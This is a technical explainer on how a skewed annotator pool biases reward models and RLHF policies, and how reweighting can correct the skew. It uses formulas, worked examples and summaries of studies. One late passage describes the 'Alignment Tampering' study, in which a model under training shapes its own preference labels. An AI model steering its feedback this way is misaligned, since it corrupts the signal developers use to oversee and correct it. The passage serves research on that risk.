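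Researchers at Stanford tested whether a model can learn national opinions from neutral conversations. They trained four small models, each on about 600 preference pairs from PRISM participants in one country (the US, Britain, Chile or Mexico), and excluded conversations about values or controversies. They then compared the models' answers to international opinion polls with those of people in each country. The US and British models matched their own countries slightly better than the other three, and the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse, but none of these differences was statistically reliable. The US and British models also differed a little in style, such as in their use of colons, but a classifier could tell their texts apart only 53% of the time.

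This result is evidence against a strong hidden transfer of opinions from neutral data, though 600 pairs may be too few to detect a weak one. It does not apply to contested pairs like $y$ and $y'$, where annotators express the disputed preference directly.

### Audits of finished reward models

Outsiders seldom have the annotations needed to train matched models, so they compare finished models with survey data. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established this method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by comparing language models' answers to US opinion polls with those of demographic groups. They found that chat models told to answer as a member of a group tended to put most of their probability on one answer, which hid the disagreement within the group.

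*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) extended the method to seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 poll questions. Elle converted the scores into a distribution over answers and measured how closely it matched the answers of 60 groups. The models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was highest for income brackets (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and low for ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). On average, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

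The overall match between models and people depended mostly on the model. In a comparison with PRISM's participants, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method of converting scores to distributions may explain part of both results. Doubling all of a model's scores leaves its ranking of answers unchanged but makes the distribution more lopsided. A model whose scores are close together gives a nearly even distribution, which best matches the most evenly divided group. On a yes-or-no question, a model at 50–50 has a match of 0.9 with a group split 60–40 and 0.6 with a group split 90–10, regardless of who its annotators were.

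With a KL penalty, the size of the gap between outputs' reward scores, as well as their ranking, affects how far the policy shifts, which is another reason to check calibration. Elle argues that rankings matter more than absolute scores, because reward models with the same preference rankings would train the same language model. That would be true if the policy instead simply chose the top-scoring output.

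In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used people's choices between model outputs instead of poll answers. They counted how often each of nine reward models ordered two replies the same way as the PRISM participant who had ranked them in their own conversation. For each of nine traits, they then computed the difference between the highest and lowest group agreement rates.

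| Trait | Range of the largest gap across the nine reward models |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |

The traits are hard to compare because the largest gap between groups tends to grow with the number of groups. If all groups had equally noisy results and no real differences, the largest gap among ten groups would be, on average, nearly twice that among three. Smaller groups also have noisier results. One reward model's 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant. The groups also wrote their own prompts and saw different replies, so one group's pairs may have been harder to predict.

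Two of the nine reward models started from the same pretrained model but learned from different preference data, and their gaps differed. For religion, the gaps were 14.9 and 9.9 points. Preference data therefore seem to affect the gaps, but datasets differ in prompts and outputs as well as annotators. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven supply of annotators explains the gaps, but do not test this.

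In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote answers to controversial questions as if it belonged to various groups. The reward model gave non-religious answers an average score of −6.3 and Buddhist ones −7.2. But GPT-4o's Buddhist answers may be caricatures, so their lower score does not necessarily mean that the reward model would penalise what Buddhists actually say.

AI models also seem to be a poor substitute for the independent human sample. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges received an annotator's demographic profile. The profile brought judgments closer to the group's for 10 of 11 models without instruction training. Of 12 instruction-trained models, it helped five, left two unchanged and made five worse.

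### Held-out annotators and individual differences

InstructGPT provides some evidence that a reward model can predict the choices of people whose labels it was not trained on. OpenAI split its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the excluded annotators' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the annotators used in training. Contractors hired without screening also preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training annotators did.

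The reward models had evidently learned more than the quirks of particular people, but all five groups came from one pool. In the running example, a reward model trained on four fifths of a pool that is 90% group A would pick $y$ and be right about 74% of the time for the remaining fifth, but 50% for the population. The unscreened contractors came from the same vendors, so they are only a partial check on recruitment.

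A more serious objection, from research on disagreement between annotators, is that a demographic imbalance in the pool might hardly matter if demographic traits only weakly predict how a person judges text.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether grouping annotators by demographics helps a model predict their labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their model had a separate output layer for each annotator. They added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, then repeated the experiment with annotators shuffled between the groups. The models with real groups did not predict labels significantly better than those with shuffled groups or no groups.

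*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) later reached a similar result by training language models to predict each annotator's label, using 147,297 annotations of qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. Including an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions when the model had been trained on some of that person's labels, but including an identifying number helped much more. For new annotators, the traits added almost nothing. The gain for annotators already in the training data came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, which worked like an identifying number.

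Predicting one person's choice is a different task from estimating a population's average, though, and weak traits can still shift an average. Suppose that the population is evenly split on a pair and the two groups are of equal size. If group membership explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in people's choices, and group A makes up a share $a$ of the pool, the pool's error is

$$(2a-1)\times\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{R^2}$$

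| Variance explained by group | Best accuracy at guessing one person's choice from their group | Error of a pool that is 90% group A |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 4 points |
| 4% | 60% | 8 points |
| 36% (the running example) | 80% | 24 points |

The studies therefore suggest that demographic skews are often smaller than in the running example, but they do not rule out errors of several points. They covered only US annotators who labelled single texts, and comparisons between outputs on disputed topics could divide groups more sharply. In an experiment by Fleisig and colleagues, cited in the 2025 study, demographic traits predicted ratings better than ID numbers did, so the question isn't settled.

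The success of identifying numbers also means that individual annotators judge in consistent, recognisable ways that their recorded traits don't capture. This is a reason to compare recruitment channels and referral branches, as well as demographic groups, in the matched-model test.

### Values inherited from the pretrained model

Reward models begin as pretrained language models and can keep preferences that no annotator supplied. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. Two of the models came from the same developer and were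 trained on the same preference data, but the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one scored variations of "Love" highest.

The researchers found the same difference in the Llama and Gemma models before any reward training. They then trained their own reward models from both, using identical data and settings. The gap was widest early in training and then narrowed, but in a run with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped shrinking a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a smaller test with Alibaba's Qwen, even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between Qwen and the other two.

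An auditor who compares two companies' reward models can therefore mistake the effect of the pretrained model for the effect of the annotators. A developer can separate the two effects by training each of two pretrained models on each group's annotations. Suppose in the running example one pretrained model adds 0.3 to the score gap in favour of $y$ and the other subtracts 0.3.

| Annotators | Score gap, pretrained model 1 | Score gap, pretrained model 2 |
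|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 1.69 | 1.09 |
| Group B only | −1.09 | −1.69 |

Within each column, changing the annotators changes the gap by 2.78, which is the true effect of composition. Comparing group A's annotators on model 1 with group B's on model 2 would give 3.38, and swapping the models would give 2.18.

Inherited preferences also make small experiments harder to interpret. With few comparisons, both reward models stay close to their common starting point, so the difference between the groups looks smaller than it would after full training. This may be one reason the Stanford researchers found no transfer of national opinions.

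### Inconsistent answers and working conditions

A preference label may also depend on when the annotator gave it. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 240 of 673 pairs differed by at least that much. Some of those paired prompts differed in meaning, but even when the meanings were equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

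Random inconsistency would hide a difference between groups rather than create one. If a share $e$ of answers are coin flips, a true share $p$ becomes

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + \frac{e}{2}$$

With $e = 0.2$, group A's 80% preference for $y$ becomes 74% and group B's 20% becomes 26%. The difference between the matched models falls from 60 points to 48, but an evenly split population stays at 50%.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the relationship between consistency and harm ratings may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the relationship is real, filtering for consistency also changes the pool's average opinion. Recorded traits explained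 little or none of the variation in consistency, so a demographic table would not show the change.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions shift annotators' preferences in one direction. In their illustration, a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to prefer one kind of reply. This raises the overall share preferring that kind of reply from 50% to 53%, and the score gap from 0 to 0.12. The gap in the running example's skewed pool is 1.05, so strain would have to be far more common or have a far larger effect to explain a skew of that size.

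The effect of strain on annotators could still be mistaken for a composition effect. If one vendor employs most of group A and gives its staff more distressing material, the groups will differ in working conditions as well as in taste. The developer can separate the two by assigning prompts and schedules at random within each group, so that both groups work under the same range of conditions. A difference in taste should persist across those conditions, whereas strain should change the same person's judgments, for instance over a long session or after a run of distressing prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest looking for sudden changes shared by many annotators, after ruling out new instructions, new topics or a new version of the language model.

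To measure inconsistency, the developer can show annotators some pairs again on another day, reword some prompts and reverse the order of the outputs. A small set of repeated items may be enough. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such checks miss annotators who each interpret a word such as "helpful" consistently but differently from one another. To detect these differences, the developer would have to interview annotators or analyse their answers across many items.

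### Repeating the test after a correction

After reweighting the data or recruiting new annotators, the developer retrains the reward model from the same pretrained model with the same settings and measures its calibration again. New people from the target population should judge the held-out pairs, because if the developer used the first sample's answers to choose the correction, the corrected model may fit both the population's preferences and that sample's chance errors.

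A smaller difference between groups does not by itself show that a correction worked. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models to give equal scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. The average gap in agreement between groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. But both models also became worse at identifying the better answer on a standard benchmark, by 3 to 11 points depending on the category. Taken to the extreme, this method would give every answer the same score, which would treat all groups equally but make the model useless. The developer should therefore report the log loss on ordinary pairs alongside the tilt on contested ones.

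The repeated test can also reveal errors that the correction could not fix. Suppose the recruited members of group B prefer $y$ 40% of the time, but group B as a whole prefers it only 20% of the time. Weighting the two groups equally would bring the prediction to 60%, still ten points above the independent sample. If the same error appears with a second pretrained model, values inherited from pretraining are an unlikely cause, and the developer should look for differences between the people who joined the pool and those who didn't.

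## Following a skew from the pool to the trained model's behaviour

Users interact with the policy, which can be more skewed than the reward model used to train it. Suppose the pool is 70% group A, close to the 71% that a single seed in group A produced after five waves of referral. On the contested pair, this pool prefers $y$ in 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% in the target population. The table shows what happens to this pair through training, assuming that the starting model is equally likely to produce either output and that the KL strength $\beta$ is 0.1.

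| Share favouring $y$ | One annotator per item | Majority vote of five per item |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the pool | 62% | 72% |
| Reward model's prediction | 62% | 72% |
| Trained policy | 99.3% | 99.991% |
| Policy after a second round with the same reward | 99.994% | over 99.9999% |

### Majority votes and forced choices

Some developers ask several annotators about each item and keep only the majority's answer. If five annotators come from the pool at random and each prefers $y$ with probability $p$, the majority prefers $y$ with probability

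$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

For $p = 0.62$ this is about 0.72. Over many pairs like this one, the fitted score gap rises from 0.49 to 0.93. Larger panels magnify the skew further, favouring $y$ 83% of the time with 15 annotators and about 99% with 101. Panels from an evenly split pool would still favour $y$ half the time, so voting only enlarges an existing skew.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent developers take majority votes before fitting a reward model. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) likewise describes a single label per item as the more common way to settle disagreements. InstructGPT's developers mostly did not take votes, because they collected only one judgment for most comparisons.

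Voting works well when an item has one true answer and annotators make random mistakes, which is how a majority vote raised the three pharmacists' accuracy from 90% to 97%. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out the noise levels at which majority voting is still the best way to recover the true label. When annotators differ in taste, however, voting removes the minority's preference as if it were a mistake.

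*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) links majority labels to overconfident classifiers on posts near the border between hateful and merely offensive. It suggests that reward models may have the same problem but does not test this. Each post had three annotators, so a 2–1 split could also mean that one of them misread the post.

Even a single annotator's choice doesn't record whether the losing answer was also acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark AI-written replies as acceptable or not. Three participants judged three replies to each prompt and could accept any number of them. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), two or more replies were each accepted by at least two participants. Keeping only the most accepted reply would have discarded 154 of the 193 acceptances for one of the three reply positions.

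Nobody in the study made a forced choice. The researchers picked single winners afterwards, and their pick was arbitrary on the 41% of prompts where the top replies tied. Leniency alone could also produce the 79%. Participants accepted 65% of the replies they saw, and if each verdict had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-supported reply. The study is good evidence that people often accept several answers, but this count isn't evidence that their verdicts differ by culture.

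### Ranking many outputs with one score

Without majority voting, a well-fitted reward model passes on the pool's skew unchanged for a single pair of outputs. With more outputs, each one gets a single score that has to summarize many comparisons.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Write $p(y,z)$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and count an output as tied with itself, so that $p(y,y) = 0.5$. With $n$ outputs, the Borda count of $y$ is

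$$B(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} p(y,z)$$

If the developer has unlimited data, compares all pairs equally often and lets each output take any score, then

$$r(y) > r(y') \iff B(y) > B(y')$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. For one pair, training stops when the predicted share equals the actual share. For many outputs, it stops when the two are equal on average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = B(y)$$

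The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

This ranking can differ sharply from the ranking by average utility, which is how much people benefit from each output on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the annotators are high-income students and the rest are low-income, with the following utilities.

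| Answer | Utility, high-income | Utility, low-income | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 70% |
| Deadlines | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 30% |

The Pell Grant answer has the highest average utility and the lowest score. Raising the low-income students' utility from 10 to 100 would not change any labels, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone. The two rankings agree under some conditions, for instance when individual deviations from the average utility are independent across outputs and follow the same well-behaved distribution.

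*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average utility training can lose. In the worst case, the best achievable average utility exceeds that of an RLHF or DPO policy by a factor that grows exponentially with how closely people's choices follow their utilities. For some ways of sampling the comparison pairs, the factor has no limit. The loss may be much smaller in ordinary cases.

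The Borda count sometimes helps a minority, because it rewards outputs that few people rank last. Suppose that everyone in group A ranks three outputs $u$, $v$, $w$ in that order, while everyone in group B ranks them $v$, $w$, $u$. If A's share of the pool is $a$, then

$$B(u) = \frac{2a + 0.5}{3}, \qquad B(v) = \frac{2.5 - a}{3}$$

The compromise $v$ comes first unless $a$ exceeds two thirds, so an evenly split pool puts $v$ first and the pool that is 70% A puts $u$ first. Halpern and colleagues point out that if the developer first takes a majority vote of a large panel on every pair, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each output wins. Group A's favourite then comes first once A makes up more than half of the pool.

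Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the one trained on both 25%. The combined model's rate was near the midpoint of the other two, as expected if reward training averages its sources. However, the two sets of comparisons were designed to differ in the instructions given to annotators, not in who the annotators were.

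Real reward models can also distort the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concludes that standard training magnifies subtle irregularities in preference data, because a reward model can rely on superficial features that happen to correlate with the preferred answers. The 62% in the table is therefore only what an ideal reward model would predict.

### How policy training sharpens a preference

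Policy training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a fixed prompt, moving a little probability from one output to another stops improving this objective when the quantity

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

is equal for all outputs. Rearranging gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

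Under the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{r(y)}$ and $e^{r(y')}$ are in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$. Slocum and colleagues substitute this to obtain $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the odds in the labels to the tenth power. For the 70% pool, $(0.62/0.38)^{10}$ is about 134, so a policy that began at even odds ends up producing $y$ 99.3% of the time. DPO has the same optimum. With $\beta = 1$, the policy would match the labels, but Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1.

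Much smaller skews can also become large.

| Group A's share of the pool | Labels favouring $y$ | Policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | Policy, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 51.2% | 62% | 99.2% |
| 55% | 53% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 62% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Near an even split, the policy's error is roughly $1/\beta$ times the error in the labels, whether that error comes from chance or bias. If 1,000 independently recruited annotators each judge the pair once, the share preferring $y$ will typically differ from an even split by 1.6 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.01$, that difference makes the policy give one of the outputs 99.8% of the time. Another 1,000 people recruited in the same way could produce a model that nearly always gives the other output.

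A representative pool doesn't prevent this sharpening. If the population prefers $y$ by 60 to 40, a perfectly representative pool and $\beta = 0.1$ give a policy that produces $y$ 98.3% of the time. The pool's make-up determines which response the policy favours, and $\beta$ determines how strongly.

Slocum and colleagues extend the formula to several outputs, provided the Bradley–Terry model fits all the comparisons. $p$ is then the share of people who like an output best. In their example, a survey on reducing income inequality, 55% of people choose one policy and 20%, 15% and 10% choose the others. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model would choose the most popular policy more than 99.99% of the time.

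Equal starting probabilities are unusual. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, generated pairs of replies to the same prompts and found that the starting model usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's probability. They suggest that length may explain this, since a text's probability shrinks with each added word. If $y$ starts out 100 times less likely than $y'$, training on the 70% pool's labels raises its probability only to 57%. If $y$ starts out 100 times more likely, $y'$ ends up with almost no probability. When an opinion can be worded in many ways, the relevant starting probability is the total over all the wordings.

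Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with $\beta = 1$, a setting at which the policy would match the reward model exactly if its starting probabilities were equal. The average KL divergence between the two was 2.23, where zero would be a perfect match. A policy would have the same divergence if it always chose outputs that the reward model predicted only 11% of people would prefer.

Annotators may reinforce the starting model's biases. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that, among equally correct replies, annotators tend to favour those more probable under the starting model. If this preference adds $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward, the optimal policy raises the starting probability to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, it squares the starting odds. Collecting more preference data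 does not remove the effect, and recruiting annotators more widely would not either if all groups share the preference.

### Repeated rounds and model-generated labels

Suppose that a developer trains a policy $\pi_1$, then makes it the new starting model and trains again with the same reward. The second policy is

$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,p^{1/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{2/\beta}$$

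Each further round adds another $1/\beta$ to the exponent, so even $\beta = 1$, which leaves a preference unchanged in one round, sharpens it over several. For the 70% pool, the policy's probability of $y$ is 62% after one round, 73% after two and 81% after three. After ten rounds it is 99.3%, the same as after a single round with $\beta = 0.1$. If the developer instead measures the KL penalty from the original model in every round, the optimum does not change between rounds.

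Compounding can happen without a separate reward model. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which a model generates several candidates, people select one, and the model retrains on the selections. When people choose among many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(y)}$ before rescaling, exactly as a round of policy training with $\beta = 1$ does. The loop is slower with two candidates at a time, and in the running example the probability of $y$ would reach 56% after one round and 93% after ten. The paper also shows that the loop need not collapse if each selection follows one of two groups' rewards at random, a design related to the training objectives discussed later.

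Adding data from outside the loop also limits the drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that mixing real data into every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the optimal distribution. In the running example, if a fifth of each round's data came from an evenly split source and each choice were made among many candidates, $y$ would level off at about 79%. The drift is harder to stop if users' tastes change along with the model. In that case, according to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a strong enough initial bias reinforces itself, and the combined share of all other outputs shrinks geometrically.

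A reward model trained on the pool's labels can also label new data. Suppose the model from the 70% pool judges 1,000 new pairs that divide the groups as $y$ and $y'$ do. If the developer draws each label at random using the predicted share, about 620 labels will favour group A's choice, and the next reward model will learn the same 62%. If the developer instead records the higher-scoring output as the winner, all 1,000 labels will favour group A's choice, as they would under a majority vote of an unlimited panel. The new dataset then contains no sign of disagreement, and the next reward model's score gaps keep widening until training stops. Under either method, the 1,000 new comparisons add no new people's opinions.

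A finished chat model that gives $y$ 99.3% of the time is not necessarily an even more one-sided judge, because a model's writing and its judgments can differ. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely shifts its judgments towards predictable writing. It also cites evidence that model judges favour familiar text and the output of related models, so their labels have biases of their own.

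The model in training can influence human labels too, because annotators usually compare that model's own outputs. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to write good answers containing the word "AI" and worse answers without it. GPT-4.1 stood in for the annotators and ranked the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs.

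Policy training then increased the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers, with no further training, raised it from 20% to 60%. The share did not rise when answers with and without the word were equally good. Hahm and colleagues deliberately planted the link between the word and quality, but similar links could arise by accident. If a starting model writes its clearest answers in the style group A likes, annotators from group B who choose the clearer answer will also push the policy towards A's style.

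### How closely real models follow the formula

The $p^{1/\beta}$ formula describes complete optimization of an isolated pair. Developers usually stop training earlier, which leaves the policy closer to its starting point. Xiao and colleagues note that early stopping reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the policy toward the same optimum.

Training on one pair also affects the answers to other prompts, because one set of parameters produces them all. If group A prefers sterner replies throughout the dataset, thousands of small skews push the policy towards sternness, and its replies may become sterner even on prompts where nobody disagreed. If A's preferences vary from prompt to prompt, the skews may partly cancel. Because the formula treats each pair in isolation, it can understate or overstate the effect on a particular prompt.

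Studies of trained models generally find the sharpening that the formula predicts. Xiao and colleagues cite the earlier comparison of language models with US opinion polls, in which models often gave the dominant opinion more than 99% of the probability. Slocum and colleagues found that a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy less well after DPO training than before.

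Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much diversity Olmo 3, an open family of language models, lost at each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

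| Version | Training on example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity during training on example answers from two other models, before any preference training. DPO accounted for more of the loss in the Instruct version, whose examples came from a wider range of sources. A third version, trained only by reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the original diversity. An auditor who blamed annotators for a narrow model could therefore be looking at the wrong training stage.

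Other researchers attribute the loss to a different stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, all the answers to a given question had essentially the same meaning. Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that differences in how varied the example answers were may explain the disagreement.

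Diversity fell especially sharply on prompts about values, with the Think version losing 78% of its diversity on prompts from PRISM. Although its answers to these prompts were similar in wording, they still tended to contradict one another, which could reflect a range of views or simple incoherence. The Instruct version's answers contradicted one another less, so it seems to have lost variety in its positions as well as its phrasing.

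Some of the loss in diversity was desirable. On six tasks with checkable answers, part of the drop came from removing wrong answers. In creative writing, both versions lost about 63% of their diversity, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Slocum and colleagues similarly argue that when disagreement between labels is random error, giving the majority extra weight removes noise. Diversity doesn't always fall, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that training on example answers can leave a model's output more varied than the texts it should resemble.

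None of these diversity studies varied who the annotators were, and Olmo 3's preference pairs came largely from models. They show that training narrows a model's answers, but not that it narrows them towards the tastes of an over-represented group. To check this, a developer could sample the trained policy many times on contested prompts, sort the answers by the position they take, and compare the shares with those in the labels and the target population. The results also show how much sharpening actually took place. Write $q$ for the trained policy's share of answers favouring $y$ and $q_0$ for the starting model's. Solving the odds formula for $\beta$ gives an effective value:

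$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}}$$

If the policy began at even odds and produced $y$ 80% of the time after training on the 70% pool's labels, the effective $\beta$ would be about 0.35, regardless of the value set in the code. The policy would be 30 percentage points above the target population, with 12 of those points coming from the labels and the other 18 added by training.

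## Reweighting the annotations already collected

In the last example, labels from a pool that was 70% group A put the policy 12 percentage points off target before policy training added to the error. A developer can try to remove that part of the error without new data by giving more weight to annotators from under-represented groups. Weighting does not correct the sharpening during policy training, which depends on $\beta$.

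A group's post-stratification weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. For the 70% pool, the weights are

$$w_A = \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.71, \qquad w_B = \frac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 1.67$$

During training, the developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by the annotator's weight. The reward model then fits the weighted share of comparisons favouring $y$ instead of the raw 62%:

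$$0.7 \times 0.71 \times 0.8 \;+\; 0.3 \times 1.67 \times 0.2 \;\approx\; 0.50$$

The score gap returns to 0, as it would with a balanced pool.

That result is an average over all the pools the developer might have recruited, and any one pool will miss it by chance. Suppose that the pool has 44 annotators from A and 19 from B, recruited independently within each group, and that each judges the pair once. The weights give each group half the say, so the standard error is

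$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{44} + \frac{0.16}{19}} \approx 0.055$$

where 0.16 is the variance of a single vote in either group. The 19 B annotators contribute 70% of the variance. An error of one standard error upwards gives 55.5%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the $p^{1/\beta}$ formula turns this into a policy that produces $y$ about 90% of the time. An equal error downwards gives about 10%.

More annotators would reduce chance error but not error from selection on unmeasured traits. Such selection would occur if the B members who join resembled group A and preferred $y$ half the time, while group B as a whole preferred it only 20% of the time.

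| | Share favouring $y$ | Policy, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted labels | 71% | 99.99% |
| Weighted labels | 65% | 99.8% |
| Target population | 50% | 50% |

Weighting removes 6 of the 21 points of error in the labels and barely changes the policy. No other pair of weights would help much, because the estimate would reach 50% only if the developer ignored group A entirely.

### From traits to weights

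The first step is to choose which traits to weight by. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to look to social science for traits that influence both who takes up annotation work and how they answer. A trait causes bias only if it does both. If left-handed people are over-represented but judge outputs like everyone else, weighting by handedness only adds noise.

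Next the developer needs each group's share of the population, usually from a census or a good survey. Censuses cover age and education but rarely politics or online habits. A company whose target population is its own users may have to survey them. Eckman and colleagues also warn that annotators do not always describe themselves accurately, which puts some of them in the wrong group.

The division then gives a weight for each group that has at least one annotator. None of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered the demographic survey was 65 or older, so there would have been nobody to weight in that age group. The developer can merge an empty group with a neighbouring one, which assumes that the two judge alike, or state that the data do not cover it.

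Large weights make an estimate depend on a few people, so survey researchers often trim, or cap, the largest ones. In a pool that is 90% A, each B annotator has a weight of 5. Capping that weight at 3 gives group A 62.5% of the total weight and makes the estimate 7.5 points too high, but it reduces the scatter. The table shows the typical error in the share preferring $y$, including both bias and chance.

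| Pool | Full weights | B's weight capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 A and 10 B | 6.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 9 A and 1 B | 21.1 points | 18.7 points |

The cap helps only in the smaller pool, where a single person would otherwise represent half the population. By Kish's formula, the 100 annotators are equivalent to 36 equally weighted ones under full weights and 54 under capped weights. A developer who chose the cap using only this effective sample size would trim too much.

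Finally, the developer should equalize people before weighting groups. If annotator $i$ belongs to group $g$ and supplied $N_i$ comparisons, each of those comparisons gets the weight

$$\frac{w_g}{N_i}$$

In the earlier pool of ten A and ten B annotators, each A annotator does nine times as much work as each B annotator. The pool is balanced by head count, so every $w_g$ is 1 and the weighted share stays at 74%. Dividing each weight by $N_i$ brings the share to 50%.

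A drawback of full equalization is that someone who judged two pairs has as much influence as someone who judged 1,000. If one person's judgments have a correlation of 0.36, as in the running example, 1,000 of them carry about 1.9 times as much information as two. A developer could therefore give the prolific annotator about twice the weight, provided that how much people annotate is unrelated to what they prefer.

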